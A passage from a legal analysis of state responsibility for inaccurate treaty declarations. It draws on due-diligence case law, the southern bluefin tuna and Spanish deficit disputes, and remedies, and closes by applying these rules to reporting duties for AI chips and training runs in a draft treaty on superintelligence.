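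A state also has to look for information. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles about cross-border harm, diligence includes "reasonable efforts by a State to inform itself" (quoted in French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice agreed with the Seabed Disputes Chamber that a state fails the standard if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If nothing points to a hidden tank, the state has no such indication to disregard.

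In assessing Serbia's means, the Court considered Serbia's distance from the events, its links with the killers and the limits that international law placed on its actions. A ministry usually has far more power over a company on its own territory, since it can demand records, send inspectors and withdraw a licence. It has less power over a foreign parent company that keeps the sales ledgers abroad, because it cannot search premises there without the other state's consent.

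A state cannot reduce what it owes by pointing to gaps in its own law. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain had let private shipyards supply warships to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that English constitutional law stopped it from interfering with private acts, and the tribunal rejected the argument. A ministry that cannot read sales records because of a confidentiality statute would likewise have to explain why the state never changed the statute. *LaGrand* is weak support for the ministry. The Court there did not expect the United States to use powers it lacked, but its order left American officials only hours to act, whereas an annual reporting duty leaves time to legislate.

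A state also cannot defend itself by showing that a proper effort would have failed. The Court called that argument irrelevant in paragraph 430. A state whose ministry audited nobody therefore cannot escape responsibility by proving that an auditor would have missed the forgeries in the company's books.

The Court has not been consistent about how far short a state's effort must fall to breach the duty. In 2007 it wrote that a state is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. In paragraph 409 of the climate opinion it restated the test for obligations of conduct without "manifestly", so that a state is responsible if it fails to take all measures within its power. In paragraph 229, on the Paris Agreement, it required states to make "best efforts" and use all the means at their disposal.

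If the 2025 wording is read literally, a ministry would breach its duty by skipping any conceivable check. The Court probably did not intend that, since it also tied diligence to what is reasonable in the state's circumstances. A claimant will still prefer to quote the 2025 opinion, while a government will prefer the 2007 judgment. But the government will have difficulty relying on that judgment, because the Court expressly declined to lay down a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something.

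### Rules and their enforcement

The Court dealt most directly with the supervision of companies in the Pulp Mills case. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and the Finnish company Botnia began operating one of them in November 2007. Argentina argued that their 1975 treaty imposed an obligation of result to prevent pollution, but the ICJ (2010) read it as an obligation of conduct. In paragraph 101, the Court traced the general duty of prevention to due diligence, which obliges a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to a neighbour's environment.

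In paragraph 197 the Court explained that, when the polluter is a company, diligence requires the state to adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. A state with good legislation can therefore still fail the standard if it does not check whether companies comply.

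Enforcement also includes punishment. French and Stephens cite the Janes claim, in which a commission held the Mexican government liable for failing to diligently prosecute and punish the killer of an American. Only the killer was responsible for the death itself.

Argentina could not show that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. Uruguay's licence required Botnia to use the best available techniques, and its environmental agency monitored the water at 16 sites, separately from the four the company monitored. On 9 January 2008 the mill's waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated organic compounds, more than twice the limit of 6. The Court found no breach, because it had no convincing evidence of "a more enduring problem". By the same reasoning, one false company return would be weak evidence that a ministry had failed to check its data, but the same omission three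 years running would suggest that it had.

Some steps are so basic that a state that omits them has not been diligent, whatever else it did. The Court treated environmental impact assessment as one such step, though it left each state to decide what the assessment should contain. A court could similarly require a state to collect company returns but let it choose how.

Uruguay did lose on another point, because it had not informed a joint river commission about the mills before giving the first environmental permits, as the treaty required. Uruguay replied that the companies had told the commission themselves, but the Court held that information from companies could not replace the state's own report. A government that files no declaration because its companies already publish their figures would presumably lose for the same reason, however diligently it supervised the companies.

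### Risk and new knowledge

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS called diligence a variable concept in its 2011 opinion (paragraphs 117 to 120). Measures that are diligent enough today may no longer be enough as science and technology advance. Riskier activities also demand more care, so a state that sponsors a mining company has to supervise extraction more strictly than a search for minerals. The Alabama tribunal had already required Britain to act in exact proportion to the risks that its failures created for the warring sides.

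In the climate opinion, the Court measured risk by both the probability and the seriousness of harm. For a declaration, the nearest equivalent is the chance that a company return is wrong, combined with the effect of the error on the national total. Suppose two large plants make 900 of a country's 1,000 tonnes, and 38 small firms make the other 100. A 10 per cent error at both large plants shifts the total by 90 tonnes, but the same error at every small firm shifts it by only 10. A ministry that can carry out only a few audits a year would find it hard to justify auditing only small firms. This is an inference from cases about physical harm, and a court might want evidence that errors at the large plants were both likely and serious.

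The Court also expects states to use readily available technology against a known risk, with some allowance for cost. If a ministry can match company returns against customs records by computer in an afternoon, checking a handful by hand may no longer be enough. International standards also count, even non-binding ones. A ministry that had never read the OPCW's guidance on thresholds would struggle to show that it had been diligent if it misapplied those thresholds.

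Under a variable standard, a government cannot be sure in advance how much work will be enough. Ridings observed that the courts called the standard for climate change "stringent" without explaining what it requires that a lower standard does not. The Court did add that judges should determine the elements of diligence objectively, so officials' sincere belief that they had done their job is not enough.

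### Whether a poorer state owes less

In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission wrote that the care expected of a state with a well-developed economy and strong institutions differs from that expected of other states. At a minimum, the Commission expected every government to be vigilant and to monitor hazardous activities on its territory.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber was more reluctant to make allowances, although tiny Nauru was one of the countries behind the request for its opinion. It held that the general rules on sponsoring states apply equally to developed and developing countries. It feared that mining companies would otherwise set themselves up in countries with the lightest obligations, which it called sponsoring states "of convenience". Its main exception was the duty to take precautions under scientific uncertainty, because the rules tie that duty to a state's capabilities.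 Even there, it based the standard on a state's actual scientific knowledge and technical capability.

In 2025 the International Court of Justice gave more weight to a state's capacity, calling it a key factor. A state that lacks the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be careless when it fails to prevent harm. But the Court refused to simply divide states into developed and developing, and held that the standard rises as a state grows richer. It added that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

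The Commission's members were still discussing how to judge diligence in July 2026. Oyarzábal agreed with Nguyen, Sall and Fathalla that each state's ability should count, but he did not want a "complete relativization" of the standard. He also raised the role of international cooperation in helping states that cannot manage alone.

Both sides have a good argument about declarations. It seems unfair to expect a ministry with two clerks to match one with a laboratory and a hundred inspectors. Yet 45 undeclared tonnes are as dangerous in a poor country as in a rich one. The Chamber's worry about convenience also applies to any company that wants to avoid having its stocks counted.

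The Boyd case, an old claim against Mexico summarised by French and Stephens, suggests how a state's limited means affect whether its effort counts as diligent. The nearest authorities were 50 miles from an attack on an American, which helped Mexico show that it had not breached its duty to protect him. Mexico still lost on its response, because the authorities made no effort to catch the attackers for days. Limited means excused the failure to prevent the attack, but not the delay in pursuing the attackers.

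Applied to reporting, this would excuse a poor state for lacking a laboratory but not for failing to ask companies for their figures. Many of the important steps are cheap. A government can pass a reporting law, send out forms, add up the answers and tell the other parties which figures it could not verify. It can also charge large plants for their inspections. A state's capacity should therefore matter less for a declaration than for pollution control, where compliance may require expensive equipment.

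### What a diligent reporting system contains

In the climate opinion, the Court describes a diligent state in general terms that fit reporting well. The state needs a national system "including legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism", and enough vigilance to make it work. The table applies that description to six parts of a reporting system. "Ruling" means a court has required the same kind of step in another field, not that it has ruled on declarations.

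| Part of the system | What its absence would suggest to a court | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty on companies to report | The state relied on goodwill and never regulated the companies | Ruling: Pulp Mills and the climate opinion on rules for private operators |
| Defined units | The ministry could not have reached a reliable total even from honest returns | Inference |
| Audits | The reporting rules existed only on paper | Ruling on monitoring in Pulp Mills; inference on how many audits are enough |
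| Cross-checks against sales and electricity data | The ministry should have known about the error | Inference from the duty to seek information |
| Penalties | Companies had little reason to obey | Ruling on enforcement in Pulp Mills and on punishment in Janes; inference on how severe penalties must be |
| Prompt correction | The ministry knew of the error and let the other parties rely on it | Inference from the rule that knowledge triggers a duty to act |

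Undefined units would be especially damaging because only the ministry is at fault. If the form does not specify whether to count a whole mixture or only the scheduled chemical in it, two honest companies can report different amounts for the same tank.

Sales data can expose an error quite precisely, because a plant's records have to balance:

production = sales + own use + closing stock − opening stock

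Suppose the site reported 80 tonnes but sold 118, used none itself, and increased its stock from 5 tonnes to 12 over the year. Its production was 118 + 0 + 12 − 5 = 125 tonnes. A ministry that had the sales and stock figures but never did this calculation would struggle to show diligence.

Electricity use is a rougher guide to production. If a typical plant uses 4 megawatt-hours per tonne and this one used 500 megawatt-hours, it probably made about 125 tonnes, but an old furnace or a meter shared with a neighbour could also explain the consumption. If this estimate does not match the company's reported production, the ministry must ask the company why, but it cannot determine from the mismatch alone what figure to declare.

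A government might also be tempted to avoid cross-checks, because a ministry that finds a gap of 45 tonnes and does nothing is in a worse position than one that never looked. The "should have learned" test reduces the advantage of not looking, since a ministry that could easily have run the check may be held responsible as if it had.

A missing part would not always be a breach. A country with three producers might send an official to each plant every month and not need electricity data. A court might also accept a law that punishes only deliberate falsehoods, because a company that fears a fine for an honest mistake may not report it.

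### Who has to prove what

The party that asserts a fact has to prove it. In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that the treaty's precautionary approach reversed this rule and required Uruguay to prove that the mill was harmless. The ICJ rejected this argument but added that a respondent should cooperate by producing any relevant evidence it has.

What this means for a claimant depends on the duty and on the kind of failure it alleges:

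| Claim | What the claimant must show | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure under an obligation of result | The true quantity, at least closely enough to rule out the declared one | The company, and sometimes its trading partners |
| Missing rules under an obligation of conduct | Diligence called for a rule that the state never adopted | Anyone, because legislation is normally public |
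| Lax enforcement under an obligation of conduct | Officials did not take steps reasonably open to them | The ministry |

An obligation of conduct is not always harder to enforce than an obligation of result. Showing that a country has no reporting law at all may be easier than establishing how much of a chemical a foreign plant made last year. Proving that a country has a reporting law but enforces it laxly remains difficult.

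Argentina complained that Uruguay had much greater access to the evidence about the mill. The Court was not persuaded, because Argentina had collected plenty of data itself and could consult Uruguay's monitoring reports. A claimant has a stronger complaint when the other state's ministry withholds its records, and can cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949 in support.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The United Kingdom could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof. But a victim state often cannot obtain direct proof from inside another state's territory, so the Court allowed it "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences had to leave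 no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and lookouts on its coast would have noticed the minelaying. The Court inferred that Albania knew, and held it responsible because it had not warned the ships.

A claimant could build a similar case about a declaration. Importers might have recorded 45 tonnes more than the state declared, satellite pictures might show lorries leaving a part of the site that was missing from the declaration, and the OPCW might have written to the ministry twice. Each fact alone could have an innocent explanation, but together they may leave only one plausible conclusion. *Corfu Channel* is about proof of knowledge, so using it to prove that a ministry skipped its audits extends the rule a little. But the rule exists because the other state controls the evidence, and that is equally true here.

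A state's refusal to disclose its files is weaker evidence than it appears. When the United Kingdom withheld naval orders in *Corfu Channel*, the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that the events did not already support.

Silence hurt Serbia more. Once the ICJ had established that Belgrade had influence and had received warnings, it noted that Serbia "has not shown that it took any initiative" to prevent the killings. Bosnia still bore the formal burden of proof, but Serbia needed evidence of its own efforts to counter Bosnia's case. A ministry that keeps dated notes of its checks, its queries to companies and their replies has such evidence ready.

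### States that failed the standard

A government cannot satisfy an obligation of conduct merely by claiming to have tried, and courts have rejected such claims several times. The Court did not believe Serbia's claim that it was powerless. In 1980, it ruled against Iran over the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, finding that the Iranian authorities knew of their duty to protect the embassy, knew that it needed help, had the means to protect it and did not use them.

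Those governments did almost nothing, so their cases do not show how a court would treat a ministry that does its work badly. The Alabama arbitration is closer, because Britain eventually ordered its officials to detain the ship, but the tribunal found that the orders came too late for anyone to carry out. A ministry that notices a wrong return in March and writes to the company in November could face the same criticism.

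The objection is stronger when a ministry's work is mediocre. Suppose a ministry has a sound law, audits a tenth of its companies each year and misses an error that a better ministry would have caught. Pulp Mills suggests that the ministry might well escape responsibility, particularly if the error occurred only once and the claimant cannot see the audit files. Negotiators who want to hold such a ministry responsible can prescribe the checks in the treaty, which makes each check a strict duty.

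## A state's liability when company records are wrong

A government accused of making a wrong declaration often responds that a company made the mistake. This defence rarely helps under an obligation of result, and it helps under an obligation of conduct only if the ministry also supervised the company properly. Either way, the claimant seldom has to prove that the company acted for the state, because the ministry itself submitted the figure.

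### The declaration is the ministry's act

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is an act of the state. The article covers every branch and rank of government, national or regional, so the state acts through the clerk who adds up company returns as much as through the minister who signs the total. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in paragraph 427 of its climate opinion, explaining that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its own duties, not the emissions themselves. Similarly, a claim about a declaration concerns what the state told the other parties, not the company's bookkeeping.

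The company whose site made 125 tonnes but reported 80 has no obligations under the treaty, because it is not a party to it. The ministry reported a figure to the OPCW that was 45 tonnes too low, and a judge compares that report with the treaty clause. A claimant therefore does not need to prove that the company was secretly an arm of the government.

A statute might make each company "solely responsible" for its return, but that only allocates responsibility under national law and does not change the state's own liability. Under Article 32, a state cannot rely on its internal law to justify failing to meet the obligations that follow from a breach.

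The same reasoning mostly settles the case of the South Korean institute whose scientists enriched uranium without telling the ministry. Even if the institute was not part of the state, South Korea owed the IAEA the reports, and they omitted the material.

Whether the company's conduct is attributed to the state can still matter under an obligation of conduct. If a company's carelessness counts as the state's own, the ministry can no longer defend itself by showing that it supervised the company well.

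### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise public authority, but only while they are exercising it. The International Law Commission gave the examples of private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out some immigration checks. A producer that fills in its own return has no such power, since it is only obeying a rule that applies to it. A private laboratory might have such power if a statute lets it certify every producer's stocks and obliges the ministry to accept its certificates. A careless certificate would then be attributed to the state, even if the laboratory exceeded its powers, under Article 7. The laboratory's work for private customers, such as testing paint, would not be attributed to the state.

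Article 8 covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Ownership is not enough, so the British government's full ownership of British Nuclear Fuels would not by itself have made the company's record-keeping an act of the United Kingdom. The state's control must extend to the particular conduct. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice found no proof that Serbia had directed the killings, so it did not attribute them to Serbia.

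If an official tells a plant manager to leave out the third area, that instruction is already an act of the state, even if the official works for the defence ministry and the ministry that compiles the declaration knows nothing about it. It is clearly also an instruction under Article 8, but the article adds little here.

Under Article 11, private conduct counts as a state's own act if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 by militants who were not then acting for Iran. The Court treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own act after Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to continue it.

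A ministry does not seem to adopt a company's bookkeeping, within the meaning of the article, just by copying the company's figure into the national total. The ministry vouches for the number but may not know how the company reached it, and the Commission distinguished adopting conduct from merely supporting it. A minister comes much closer to adoption by defending the plant's log before the treaty body after learning that a manager falsified it.

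In his July 2026 statement on due diligence, Oyarzábal asked the Commission to clarify whether diligence also affects attribution. He noted that states can be responsible for harm connected with private conduct that is not attributable to them, and that nobody has yet clearly distinguished the duties of states from those of companies.

### The company's error under each kind of duty

A state that promised an accurate figure breaches the treaty if the figure is wrong, even when a company's error or fraud is the cause. Such error or fraud may prevent a breach if the treaty requires only a faithful report of properly kept records.

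A government deceived by a company might plead force majeure, arguing that the fraud was beyond its control. The argument is more plausible if the forged records would have fooled any inspector. But Article 23 excludes the defence when a state has assumed the risk of the situation, and a state that guarantees a figure about its own industry has arguably assumed the risk that companies will lie.

The International Court of Justice considered how an obligation of conduct applies to private companies' greenhouse gas emissions in paragraph 428 of its climate opinion. Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for these emissions because private conduct is not attributable to a state. The Court replied that due diligence requires states to regulate the companies. A claim that a state regulated them poorly concerns the state's "own actions or omissions", so the question of attributing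 the companies' conduct to the state "does not arise".

A ministry is therefore responsible for its supervision, which is judged by the elements of diligence already described, such as rules, audits and responses to warnings. The table is based on the assumption that a treaty requires either a true figure or diligent effort to obtain one.

| What went wrong | Obligation of result | Obligation of conduct |
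|---|---|---|
| A plant clerk forgot one area, and sound checks missed it | Breach | No breach |
| A company hid a tank and forged its sales records | Breach, unless force majeure applies | No breach if no reasonable check would have exposed it |
| A company hid a tank, and the ministry ignored two letters about missing stock | Breach | Breach |
| A private laboratory with statutory powers certified the stock carelessly | Breach | Probably a breach, because the laboratory's carelessness is the state's |
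| The company reported correctly, but an official typed the wrong figure and nobody checked it | Breach | Probably a breach |

### Damage that nobody has to pay for

The Seabed Disputes Chamber held in its 2011 opinion that a state sponsoring a mining company is liable for damage only if the state failed to carry out its own responsibilities and this failure caused the damage. It refused to presume the causal link.

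Suppose a contractor causes damage of $500 million and has assets of $80 million. If the sponsoring state was diligent, the victims recover $80 million and bear the other $420 million. The Chamber considered whether the sponsor should cover the remainder and concluded that existing rules did not provide for it. It acknowledged the gap and suggested that the International Seabed Authority might consider a trust fund for damage that neither the contractor nor the sponsor covers.

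If a sponsor is careless but its contractor causes no damage, the general law applies. The sponsor has still committed a wrong but owes no compensation.

If a company deceives a diligent ministry and the state's declaration is wrong as a result, the state has not breached a treaty that imposes only an obligation of conduct. The company is not bound by the treaty, so another government that relied on the declared figure of 80 tonnes may have no international claim against anyone. The ministry would still have to act once it learned the truth.

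A trust fund would be less useful here than in deep-sea mining, because governments usually want to know where the other 45 tonnes are, and money would not help them find out. Negotiators could do more by making accuracy an obligation of result, or by adding a strict duty to correct a false figure within a fixed number of days after its discovery.

### Japan's southern bluefin tuna

An unreported catch of southern bluefin tuna can be worth a lot of money. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) limits the total catch and divides it among its members, who report what their vessels take. The figures come from logbooks that fishing crews fill in, much as the figures in a chemical declaration come from storeroom records.

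In 2005 Australia presented evidence that Japanese wholesale markets had sold far more of the fish than official catches could explain. Australia and Japan agreed to an independent review, which reported in 2006. Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, describe why the market data were hard to interpret. Supermarkets bought some tuna directly, some fish passed through more than one auction, and traders could keep frozen tuna in storage for years. The markets also sold imports, including fish from Australian farms. In outline, the calculation is:

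unreported catch = auction sales + direct sales − fish counted twice − imports − reported Japanese catch

Each term except the last needed an assumption or a correction, and the reviewers could not agree on all of them and produced two sets of estimates. Polacheck and Davies write that, under either set, the total unreported catch since 1990 exceeded the catch Japan had reported. They put the discrepancy at about 178,000 tonnes for 1985 to 2005, and the excess over agreed national allocations at about 133,000 tonnes for 1994 to 2005, after the CCSBT's creation.

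The calculation could not show whose boats had caught the fish. New Zealand's fishery report *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)* records that the review could not determine where the catch came from, and that Japan did not accept its findings. The CCSBT's scientists worked on the assumption that Japanese vessels had taken a significant share. Polacheck and Davies found some support for this, since little fishing by non-member vessels had been reported in the main grounds. A surveillance flight in December 1996 had also found at least 50 longline vessels in an area that Japan had officially closed, and observers identified 40 of them as Japanese.

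In legal fishing, however, observers on Japanese vessels recorded catch rates no higher than those in the logbooks. The missing fish therefore probably did not result from crews simply writing down too few tuna on ordinary trips. Polacheck (2012), in *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna*, considered it plausible that crews had recorded the fish as other species or had misreported where they were fishing.

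Japan admitted a much smaller excess of 1,790 tonnes. Its own report to the commission, CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season*, gave its catch for that season as 7,855 tonnes against an allocation of 6,065.

In October 2006, the members cut Japan's binding allocation to 3,000 tonnes a year for 2007 to 2011, according to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation*. Australia kept its 5,265 tonnes. Japan lost 3,065 tonnes a year, or 15,325 tonnes over five years. That total is more than eight times the excess Japan admitted for 2005, but only about a ninth of the estimated excess since 1994. The size of the cut looks like a bargain between governments that disagreed about the facts, not a calculation of what Japan owed. The table still listed Japan's "nominal" catch as 6,065 tonnes, and the members later agreed to develop a process for returning Japan to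 its nominal share, according to a CCSBT meeting report.

If Japan was obliged to report the true catch, the crews' lies to Tokyo would not have been a defence against a legal claim by another member. But to win a claim for the whole amount, that member would have had to prove that vessels for which Japan reported took the fish, which the market review could not show for most of the tonnage. Under an obligation of conduct, the claimant could have pointed to years of warnings and to thin monitoring, since scientific observers covered only 4 per cent of the tuna that Japan's fleet reported catching in 2005. Japan could have answered that it sent patrol vessels, required catch reports every ten days and tightened its rules after the 1996 flight. The result of such a case is hard to predict, which may help explain why the members settled the matter with quotas.

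### Spain's deficit figures

Spain's case arose under a rule that makes fault part of the offence. EU countries report their government deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, twice a year. A 2011 regulation allows the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, to fine a country that misrepresents these data "intentionally or by serious negligence".

On 30 March 2012 Spain reported its deficits for 2008 to 2011. Seven weeks later it told Eurostat that several regions had spent €4.5 billion more than the report showed. Valencia accounted for €1.9 billion of this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017), Valencia's audit office had year after year approved accounts that left out some health spending, although the region's court of auditors had repeatedly warned about the irregularities.

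The Council fined Spain in July 2015. It started from 5 per cent of the missing Valencian spending:

5% × (€29m + €378m + €624m + €862m) = €94.65 million

It then reduced the fine by 80 per cent, to €18.93 million, partly because a single regional authority was responsible and the national statistical authorities had cooperated. Spain asked the judges to annul the fine, or at least reduce it. It argued, among other things, that only the €862 million for 2011 should count, which would have cut the fine to €8.62 million. The judges rejected every argument.

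Several of those arguments could easily come up in a dispute about a treaty declaration:

- Spain said that the figures were provisional and that EU rules let it revise them. The judges replied that the duty to report revisions exists alongside the power to fine, and does not cancel it.
- It said that the error had not disrupted the EU's economic surveillance. The regulation did not require any such effect.
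- It relied on the fact that only one region was at fault. The judges measured negligence by how far Spain fell short of the care it owed in "drawing up and checking the data", not by how widespread the irregularities were.
- It had reported the problem itself. That could reduce the fine, but it could not make the earlier conduct any less negligent.

Spain also argued that the fine was retroactive, because the regulation took effect in December 2011 and most of the bad accounts were older. The judges treated the March 2012 report as the infringement, so the fine was not retroactive. This supports the view taken here that a state commits its wrong when it files the declaration, even if the company's books had been wrong for years.

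The case has limits as a precedent. It applied EU law, which has its own penalties, and it concerned Valencia, a region whose acts count as Spain's under Article 4, whereas a private company's accounts would not. Because the fine required negligence, the judges did not decide whether a careful country with wrong figures would have breached its basic duty to report. Still, their test, like paragraph 428 of the climate opinion, concerns the state's own checking, and it would work equally well for data from companies.

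### What a state owes for a wrong declaration

The ordinary law of state responsibility governs the consequences of a breach unless the treaty replaces it. The International Court of Justice found no intention to exclude that law in the Paris Agreement, whose compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot settle disputes or award remedies. A procedure for amending declarations is therefore unlikely, on its own, to exclude other remedies. The error clause in the US tax agreements is more likely to count as a special rule, at least for minor errors, because it specifies what each government must do about them.

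The state must first **correct** its declaration, because a breach does not end the duty to perform. A state that declared 80 tonnes instead of 125 must still declare 125. The Court said that a tribunal could order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt an adequate one. A tribunal could presumably order an accurate declaration on the same basis.

Cessation applies if the breach is continuing. If the ministry's form tells every company to apply the one-tonne threshold separately, the state must change the form, or next year's total will be wrong too. It is less clear whether a single wrong figure is a continuing breach for as long as it stays on file. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a completed act does not become a continuing one merely because its effects last. The state could argue that it completed the act on the day it filed, and the other parties could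 answer that it owes them a true figure every day until it sends one. In practice, the state must correct the figure either way, so the question matters mainly for calculating how long the breach lasted.

A state owes assurances and guarantees of non-repetition only if the circumstances call for them, and a single misplaced decimal point probably does not. Japan's response to its excess catch in 2005 shows what a serious guarantee might contain, although no court ordered it. From April 2006 the government gave each vessel its own quota, required a numbered tag on every fish, limited landings to eight ports and had officials inspect every landing.

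A claimant does not need to show damage for any of these three. Paragraph 433 of the climate opinion confirms that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". To obtain reparation, however, the injured state must prove damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the damage and the breach.

Suppose State B notices the missing 45 tonnes in its own trade records and spends €2 million on satellite images and laboratory tests to find them. The false declaration caused this expense fairly directly, because B would not have needed the images and tests if the declaration had been right. Suppose B also claims €30 million because the undeclared chemical pushed down the price its own producers could charge. That claim is much weaker, because prices move for many reasons and the production itself would have lowered the price even if the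 other state had declared it.

The company's fraud does not cancel a proven claim against the state. The Court has held that a state cannot escape reparation just because its wrongful act was one of several causes of the damage, though responsibility may have to be divided. Where the damage is certain but its extent is not, a court may in exceptional cases award a rounded sum based on fairness.

Reparation can take the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction. For a wrong figure, restitution will often mean little more than correcting the record. Compensation covers losses that have a financial value. A government's sense of having been misled has no financial value, so it calls for satisfaction, such as an apology or a tribunal's formal statement that the declaration breached the treaty.

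The rules on compensation may soon become more detailed, because the International Law Commission is studying them. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, pointed out that tribunals describe the causal link in different words, including "proximate cause" and "foreseeability". He argued that the test should take account of the duty breached. That would suit reporting clauses, which serve different purposes. If the parties exchange figures so that each can plan its own production, the clause is meant to prevent harm such as losses from bad planning. A clause that serves only to detect weapons programmes is not meant to protect a chemical company from lost sales.

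### Which states may complain

When a state breaches a treaty with one other state, that other state is the obvious claimant. When a treaty has many parties, who may complain depends on whether the duty protects a common interest. The International Court of Justice held that the climate treaties protect such an interest, so every party has a legal interest in compliance and may complain even about a breach that did not harm it. Lawyers call such duties obligations *erga omnes partes*, meaning that each party owes them to all the others.

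The Court spoke of the main duties to limit emissions and did not rule that every reporting clause has this character. The case for including declarations is strong in an arms treaty, because without them no party can judge whether the others are complying. It is weaker for trade statistics that mainly help two customs offices.

A state that has not itself been injured can demand less than one that has. It may seek correction, an end to the breach and guarantees against repetition, and it may ask the wrongdoer to make reparation to the injured state, but it cannot claim money for itself. Oyarzábal leaves open whether such a state may seek compensation on the injured state's behalf, and whether it may do so even if the injured state has asked only for the breach to stop.

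Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility also treats every other party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all. A breach of a disarmament treaty might do this where each state disarms only because the rest do. A secret stockpile could meet that test, but a forgotten 45 tonnes of an industrial chemical almost certainly would not.

Under Article 45, a party also loses its right to bring a claim if it validly waives the claim or its conduct shows it has accepted that the claim has lapsed. A government that accepts an amended declaration should therefore say whether it regards the matter as closed. These rules do not give any tribunal jurisdiction, so unless the treaty or another agreement does, the complaint will go to the treaty body or through diplomatic channels.

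### Recourse against the company at home

National law mostly governs how the state recovers its costs from the company. Ministries can prosecute, withdraw a licence, impose fines or sue for the loss. Japan's 2006 rules made it an offence for companies to knowingly buy or process illegally caught tuna, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 yen, or both. In serious cases the fishers also lost their whole quota for the next five years.

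The lost quota was probably the stronger deterrent. World Fishing reported that Australia's fisheries minister valued the overcatch of up to 178,000 tonnes at $6–8 billion, which works out at more than $33,000 a tonne. At that price, the maximum fine was worth less than a fifth of a tonne of fish.

Penalties for knowing falsehoods, such as Britain's for chemical producers, do not let the state pursue anyone for an honest mistake, even if the mistake has put the state in breach of an obligation of result. A government can partly close this gap with a licence condition that requires the company to repay whatever its incorrect return costs the state, even if the error was honest. The state can still recover only what the company has, and a small trader may have no assets left by the time an international claim ends.

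Prosecuting the company may help a state show diligence under an obligation of conduct, provided that enforcement was already working before the state submitted its declaration. Under an obligation of result, a conviction may hurt the state's defence, because the criminal court will have established that the company's return was false.

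## Applying the rules to an inaccurate declaration of AI compute

No treaty in force in December 2026 appears to require states to declare their AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of measures for international AI agreements, all of them proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites binding rules from China, the European Union and California, but these govern how companies use, disclose and test AI systems. Under American export controls, companies keep records of where chips go, but they keep them for the US government, not for other states.

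For now, a lawyer can apply the rules on declarations only to draft text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, contains a complete draft treaty with notes. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building an AI that far surpasses people, and it relies on states to find, declare and gather their AI chips. The paper describes many of the draft's numbers as guesses. The draft leaves disputes to an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. A court might never interpret such a text, but negotiators could easily borrow its wording for a treaty that does come before a court.

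### The draft's reporting duties

Most of the draft is in the present tense (a party "ensures", "submits" or "provides" something), while a few clauses use "shall". Under Article I, each party "implements and carries out all other obligations, measures, and verification arrangements", which covers clauses in either form. A government could still argue that only the "shall" clauses bind it, since the OSPAR arbitrators drew conclusions from the choice of verbs, but Article I makes that argument weak.

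The table classifies the main duties. Parties report to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's counterpart to the OPCW's staff.

| Provision | What the party owes | Probable kind of duty | What the text leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV(2) | A report of any training run above a set size, before it starts | Result | Private runs that the government did not know about |
| IV(2)(g) | A report and a halt once it "discovers" such a run | Result, from discovery onwards | Which size limit applies, and how soon the report is due |
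| V(1) | It "ensures" that all covered chip clusters are in declared facilities | Result, though only narrowly | Whether a hidden private cluster puts the state in breach |
| V(2) | "Reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips | Conduct | How small a sale a diligent state must notice |
| V(3) | All covered clusters located, inventoried and consolidated within 120 days | Result | Whether anyone could do this for the smallest clusters |
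| V(5) | A register within 120 days, then an "updated and accurate" one at least every 90 days | Result, for both date and contents | The day the figures refer to, and whose clusters are "their" clusters |
| V(6) | Notice of a planned chip transfer at least 14 days ahead | Result | Who counts the chips while they travel |

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters. Article IV(2) applies to runs above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), an amount that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips could complete in about a week. It covers runs by the state and by "any entity within its jurisdiction". A government can always report a run it knows about, so its duty to report those runs is an obligation of result.

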